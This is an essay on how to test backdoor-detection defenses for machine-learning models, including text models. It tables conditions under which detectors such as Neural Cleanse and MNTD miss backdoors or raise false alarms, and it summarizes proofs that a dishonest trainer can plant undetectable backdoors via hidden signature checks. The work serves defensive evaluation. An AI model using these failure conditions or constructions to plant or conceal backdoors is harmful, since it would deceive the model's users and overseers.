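| Method | Unstated condition | What varied | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Enough classes to show what is normal | Two classes instead of ten or more | Missed backdoor |
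| Neural Cleanse | A network like those in the original tests | 19 to 152 layers instead of at most 16 | Missed backdoors and false alarms |
| SCAn | Enough classes to show what is normal | Two classes | Missed backdoor |
| ABS | Heavy poisoning | 11% poisoned data instead of 50% | Missed backdoor (disputed) |
| MNTD | A model trained about as long as the developers' test models | Eight epochs instead of four | False alarm |
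| PICCOLO, DBS and a meta-classifier for text | A backdoor planted with typical training settings | Lighter or heavier training | Missed backdoor |
| TrojAI detectors | Models from a familiar competition round | Models from the next round | Not reported separately |
| Haystack scanner | A training run that leaves clear traces | The random seed | Missed backdoor |
| TokenScanner | A trigger that affects few tokens | A trigger that affects more than 900 | Missed backdoor |
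| NAD | Default settings that suit the dataset | ImageNet-1K instead of small images | Ruined model |
| BackdoorBench (a test, not a defense) | Fully trained poisoned models | The learning-rate schedule | Wrong cost |

Most of these errors have one of five causes, and each cause calls for a different kind of test. Neural Cleanse and SCAn rely on a statistic that needs many classes, which a tester can work out without running an experiment. ABS and TokenScanner assume that the backdoor sits in one neuron or a few tokens, so a tester has to plant backdoors in several ways and see where they end up. MNTD, DBS and BaDExpert use thresholds that may not suit a new kind of model. A tester can find half of that problem, the false alarms, by running the detector on clean models for the new task.

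MNTD's score also rises with longer training. This confound shows up only when some clean models train longer than the backdoored ones. Xu, Xu and Zhu exposed a faulty baseline in BackdoorBench by adding a control. Nobody has yet established why Neural Cleanse fails on deep networks.

### Why a claim needs limits

Developers might hope to avoid such lists by building a defense that works everywhere. Two theoretical results show why they can't.

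*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest training service can plant backdoors that no efficient test will find. Its example is a bank that pays such a service to train a loan classifier. One construction uses digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message comes from the holder of a secret key. The service adds a signature check to the finished model. If a few unimportant digits of an application form a valid signature, the model approves the loan. Otherwise it answers as before. Nobody without the key can produce a valid signature, so a tester who can only query the model cannot feasibly find an input on which it differs from the original.

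A second backdoor construction stays hidden even from a tester who sees the weights and the training data. The attacker runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. The proof covers two simple kinds of model and does not extend to the deep networks in the table.

Both constructions require control over the training or the finished model, which an attacker who only contributes poisoned images doesn't have. Goldwasser and colleagues think that backdoors planted by data poisoning would probably not be undetectable in this sense. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* proves that if poisoned examples can teach a model the rule that defines a trigger, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training. But defenders seldom have such examples, and the proof is about reconstructing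 the rule, not detecting that a backdoor exists.

Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, need no cryptography. They ask how much training data a universal detector would require. Let $|\mathcal X|$ be the number of different examples that could possibly occur. The detector sees all $N$ training examples and knows exactly how clean data are distributed. Its error rate, averaged over clean and poisoned datasets, must be at most $\alpha$ for every pair of clean and poisoned distributions whose distance is at least $1-\beta$, where a distance of 1 means no overlap. They prove that this requires

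$$N\ \ge\ \frac{\log 2\alpha}{2}+\sqrt{\frac{(\log 2\alpha)^2}{4}+\big(\beta|\mathcal X|-1\big)\log\frac{1}{2\alpha}}$$

The minimum grows roughly with the square root of $\beta|\mathcal X|$. To see why, suppose clean examples are spread evenly over all possibilities and poisoned ones over an unknown thousandth of them. Until an example repeats, both kinds of dataset look like lists of unrelated examples. Repeats become likely only when $N$ approaches the square root of the number of possibilities in that thousandth.

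For an error rate of 10% and $\beta = 0.001$, the formula gives a minimum of about $10^{3697}$ images for CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For Iris, a small table of flower measurements with 150 examples, the minimum is about 60.

The theorem covers every conceivable distribution, including ones that look nothing like photographs, so it does not show that detection on real images must fail. Pichler and colleagues stress that detectors can work in specific scenarios. They also prove that detection is possible when the number of different examples is small enough. The amount of data that guarantees success is then proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, where $\gamma$ is the poisoning rate, so even in this idealized setting a guarantee that leaves out the poisoning rate is incomplete. With ten possible examples and the same $\alpha$ and $\beta$, about 26,500 training examples are enough at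 a poisoning rate of 10%, compared with about 2.65 million at 1%.

### Writing the claim down

A testable claim gives a range for every condition that could matter and the error rates it promises within that range:

$$\text{miss}(c)\le a\quad\text{and}\quad\text{false alarm}(c)\le b\qquad\text{for every } c \in C$$

Here $c$ is one combination of conditions, such as the number of classes, the network and the poisoning rate, and $C$ is the set of combinations that the claim covers. The original experiments on Neural Cleanse would suggest a claim about patch triggers in image classifiers with 10 to 2,622 classes and at most 16 layers, at poisoning rates of 10% to 20%. This is much narrower than the published threat model, but it would tell the owner of a two-class model that her model isn't covered. Tang and colleagues partly state this scope for SCAn, saying that they evaluated it only on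 image classification, but they give no minimum number of classes.

A stated limit on a defense helps users only if they can check whether their model falls within it. They can check the number of classes or layers but not the poisoning rate, so a detector that works only at poisoning rates above 20% is of little use to them, even if its developers disclose this. Developers can therefore choose any range for conditions that users can check, but for other conditions they need to cover everything that an attacker or model maker might plausibly do.

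### Starting with the formula

Before training any models, a tester can put unusual numbers into the defense's own formula. Qiu and colleagues needed no experiment to prove that Neural Cleanse passes every two-class model. The same approach gives a rule for four classes. Call the norms $t_1<t_2<t_3<t_4$. The median $m$ is halfway between $t_2$ and $t_3$, and after some algebra the anomaly index exceeds 2 only if

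$$m-t_1\ >\ 1.4826\,(t_4-t_2)$$

The target label's norm must therefore be below the median by about one and a half times the range of the other three norms. A backdoored model with norms of 15, 70, 80 and 100 meets this condition, because the target's norm of 15 is 60 below the median of 75 and the required distance is 44.5. If the largest norm is 140 instead of 100, the required distance rises to about 104. Neural Cleanse then cannot detect a trigger of any size, because even a norm of zero would be only 75 below the median.

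Other decision rules allow similar checks. PICCOLO's first test requires an ASR above 90%, which suggests trying weaker backdoors. TokenScanner compares the top five tokens with the top 20, so an obvious test is a trigger that affects more than 20 tokens. These checks take almost no effort and show where experiments are most likely to find a failure.

### Choosing combinations

Testing one condition at a time can miss failures that need two conditions together. Neural Cleanse classified both VGG19 models correctly on CIFAR10 but raised a false alarm with the same network on traffic signs. But testing every combination quickly becomes a lot of work, since four conditions with three values each require 81 tests.

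Software testers solve this problem with covering arrays, small sets of tests that together include every combination of any two conditions, or of any three or more if the tester wants. Conditions that vary continuously, such as the poisoning rate, first have to be reduced to a few values, as *Systematic Training and Testing for Machine Learning Using Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2022) points out. For four conditions with three values each, nine tests cover every pair:

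| Test | Classes | Network | Poisoning rate | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ResNet-18 | 0.5% | Short |
| 2 | 2 | VGG-19 | 5% | Standard |
| 3 | 2 | Vision transformer | 20% | Long |
| 4 | 10 | ResNet-18 | 5% | Long |
| 5 | 10 | VGG-19 | 20% | Short |
| 6 | 10 | Vision transformer | 0.5% | Standard |
| 7 | 100 | ResNet-18 | 20% | Standard |
| 8 | 100 | VGG-19 | 0.5% | Long |
| 9 | 100 | Vision transformer | 5% | Short |

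Each of the 54 pairs of values occurs exactly once. Changing one condition at a time from a standard setting also takes nine tests but covers only 30 of the pairs. Single changes are still the best way to find the cause of a failure. If test 6 fails, the tester can replace the transformer with a ResNet-18, then raise the poisoning rate, and see which change restores detection.

*Requirements-driven Test Generation for Autonomous Vehicles with Machine Learning Components* (2019) reports that, in studies of real software, testing combinations of two to four inputs revealed more than 90% of failures. Nobody has shown that this holds for backdoor defenses, and the figure includes combinations of three and four inputs, which the nine tests only partly cover. If a defense fails only with one particular combination of three values, there is a one in three chance that the nine tests include it.

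Abad and colleagues recommend choosing diverse test values over a larger number of similar ones, for example a convolutional network and a transformer instead of three versions of ResNet. They likewise recommend including attacks that are hard to notice in different places, such as the image, the network's internal signals and its weights, along with simple attacks such as BadNets.

Some combinations may not produce a working backdoor, particularly at a poisoning rate of 0.5%. The tester therefore has to measure the attack success rate of every backdoored model and report failed attacks separately. Otherwise a detector could appear to miss backdoors that don't exist, or a removal method could get credit for removing them.

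### Clean models and fixed thresholds

Each of the nine tests should also include clean models trained with the same recipe. Pichler and colleagues say that almost all defense papers evaluate only backdoored models and don't report false alarms. This criticism is too harsh on detectors such as Neural Cleanse, ABS and MNTD, whose developers tested clean models, but it fits other defenses better. Abad and colleagues found that most papers don't discuss how the defense affects a clean model, although more have begun to. They recommend reporting an unpoisoned model's clean accuracy after the defense has run.

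The tester also has to fix the detection threshold before she sees the scores. Suppose a detector gives random scores to ten clean and ten backdoored models. If she picks the threshold that works best on these 20 models, the detector's measured accuracy will average about 62%, and in about one case in five it will reach 70% or more. With a threshold fixed in advance, it would average 50%. Fixing the threshold first also reveals the training confound, because clean models that trained for longer would produce false alarms in tests 3, 4 and 8.

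Abad and colleagues ask developers who tune their own defense to put the same effort into tuning rival defenses, or else to use default settings for all of them. Equal effort makes the comparison fair, but the test is unrealistic if the tuning relies on the attacker's trigger.

Researchers can also write down in advance what they expect and which results would count as a failure. Xu, Xu and Zhu did this 25 times in their study of BackdoorBench and reported the predictions that failed. They kept the records themselves instead of using a public registry, so the only evidence of when they wrote the predictions is their own. They also disclosed that they made six analysis decisions after seeing data, including one made after seeing the outcome it affected.

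### How many models are enough

Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. If its true false alarm rate is $p$, the probability of that result is $(1-p)^{13}$. The largest rate that still gives the result at least a 5% chance is

$$p_{\max}=1-0.05^{1/13}\approx 21\%$$

This is a one-sided 95% bound. The Clopper–Pearson interval, an exact method that *Position* (2025) describes for small samples, splits the 5% between an upper and a lower limit and gives an upper limit of about 25%. Getting the one-sided bound below 5% would require 59 clean models without a false alarm, and getting it below 1% would require 299. For Neural Cleanse's original six clean models, the upper bound on the false-alarm rate is 39%.

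The same method applies to detection. Bullwinkel and colleagues detected 36 of 41 backdoors, which gives a Clopper–Pearson interval of 74% to 96% for the detection rate. Even this interval is too narrow for a general claim, because it treats 41 very similar models as independent draws from all the models the claim covers.

Small samples can still reveal large failures. Suppose each of the nine tests uses seven clean and seven backdoored models. A detector that misses half the backdoors in one test has less than a 1% chance of catching all seven. If it raises no false alarms on the 63 clean models, the upper bound on its average false alarm rate is below 5%. But the bound for any single test is 35%, so the results can't show that the rate is below 5% under every combination of conditions.

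With nine tests, a detector may look bad in one of them by chance. A detector whose actual false alarm rate is 5% has about a one-in-three chance of flagging two or more of the seven clean models in at least one test. Before calling this a failure, the tester should repeat that test with newly trained models, because reusing the old ones would only reproduce the result.

Abad and colleagues recommend repeated runs for removal methods too, reporting the average and a measure of spread such as the standard deviation or the interquartile range (the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles). These summaries can hide how often a repair fails, which is the most important result. If a repair leaves an ASR of 2% in eight runs and 95% in two, the average is 20.6%, which describes none of the runs, and the interquartile range is zero. The share of runs in which the repair failed would be more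 useful, and with only ten runs, researchers can publish every result.

Developers should publish their defenses' failures in as much detail as the successes. Qiu and colleagues ask them to examine and explain the cases where their defenses fail, because users otherwise gain false confidence. The software could enforce some of these limits. Neural Cleanse could return no result for a model with two classes, which would be more informative than an index of 0.67 and a "clean" verdict.

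### What a "clean" verdict is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a user loses when she relies on a detector that doesn't work in her case. Let $\pi$ be the probability that a model has a backdoor before the scan, $d$ the detection rate and $f$ the false alarm rate. After a "clean" verdict, the probability of a backdoor is

$$P(\text{backdoor}\mid\text{“clean”})=\frac{\pi(1-d)}{\pi(1-d)+(1-\pi)(1-f)}$$

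On the TrojAI benchmark, Yan and colleagues found that PICCOLO detected 81% of backdoored models and falsely flagged 4% of clean ones. If users scanned 10,000 downloaded models and 1% had backdoors, the same rates would produce about 81 correct detections and 396 false alarms.

| | Detection rate 81% | Detection rate 0% |
|---|---|---|
| Backdoored models that pass | 19 | 100 |
| Clean models that pass | 9,504 | 9,504 |
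| Risk after a "clean" verdict | 0.20% | 1.04% |

If the detector works as well as it did on the benchmark, a "clean" verdict lowers the risk from about 1% to 0.2%. If it detects nothing, as was nearly the case for PICCOLO on SST-2, the risk stays at about 1%, rising slightly because false alarms remove some clean models and no backdoored ones. The user sees the same verdict in both cases, so she may believe her risk is 0.2% when it is about 1%.

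Usually she doesn't know which case applies. If she gives the detector an even chance of working on her kind of model, its effective detection rate is 40.5%, and a "clean" verdict lowers her risk only to 0.62%. Raising the benchmark detection rate from 81% to 99% would lower that risk to 0.53%. Better evidence about where the detector works would help more. If she could be 90% sure that it works on her model, the risk would fall to 0.28% with the same detector. These figures assume that backdoors are equally common where the detector works and where it fails, which is optimistic if attackers know its weaknesses.

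### The cost of testing

Developers can object that nobody has enough computing power to do all this. The runs that Abad and colleagues completed took nearly an hour and a half each on average, or 170 days of computing in total. With preparation and failed runs, the project used the full annual allowance of two accounts on the Dutch national supercomputer. Some runs on ImageNet-1K needed more than 300 gigabytes of memory. A single group could not test all 183 surveyed defenses this way.

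Testing every combination of conditions takes a long time, but a covering array takes much less. Abad and colleagues' main comparison had 240 combinations for each of 13 defenses. A covering array of 20 combinations would still include every pair of values, and testing all 13 defenses with it would take about 16 days at the same average time per run. The averages would be less precise and the results wouldn't show how much they vary by chance, so the tester should spend some of the saved time on repeats.

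Many failures take far less computing to find. Qiu and colleagues ran all the experiments in their 2022 study on one computer with a consumer graphics card. Xu, Xu and Zhu used 118 GPU-hours, or about five days on one GPU, to produce their table of how much eight defenses degrade models without backdoors, for seven attacks. Both studies used small images, and testing large language models would take much more computing. But a tester who checks the formula first and then tries the most doubtful conditions can stop as soon as she finds a reliable counterexample.

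Researchers can also share the cost of testing. They can test any number of detectors on the same set of trained clean and backdoored models, and Abad and colleagues propose a public list of baseline results so that groups need not repeat the same experiments. Some of the models need to be hidden, as in TrojAI, or developers will gradually fit their detectors to the set. For models in critical systems, Reese and colleagues recommend that organizations set up a dedicated testing team or certification body, which could spread the cost over many users.

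Developers who lack the resources for a broad test can make a narrower claim, which requires no further testing. If they have tested only ResNets on CIFAR-10, they can say so in the threat model and have the software warn anyone who loads a different kind of model.
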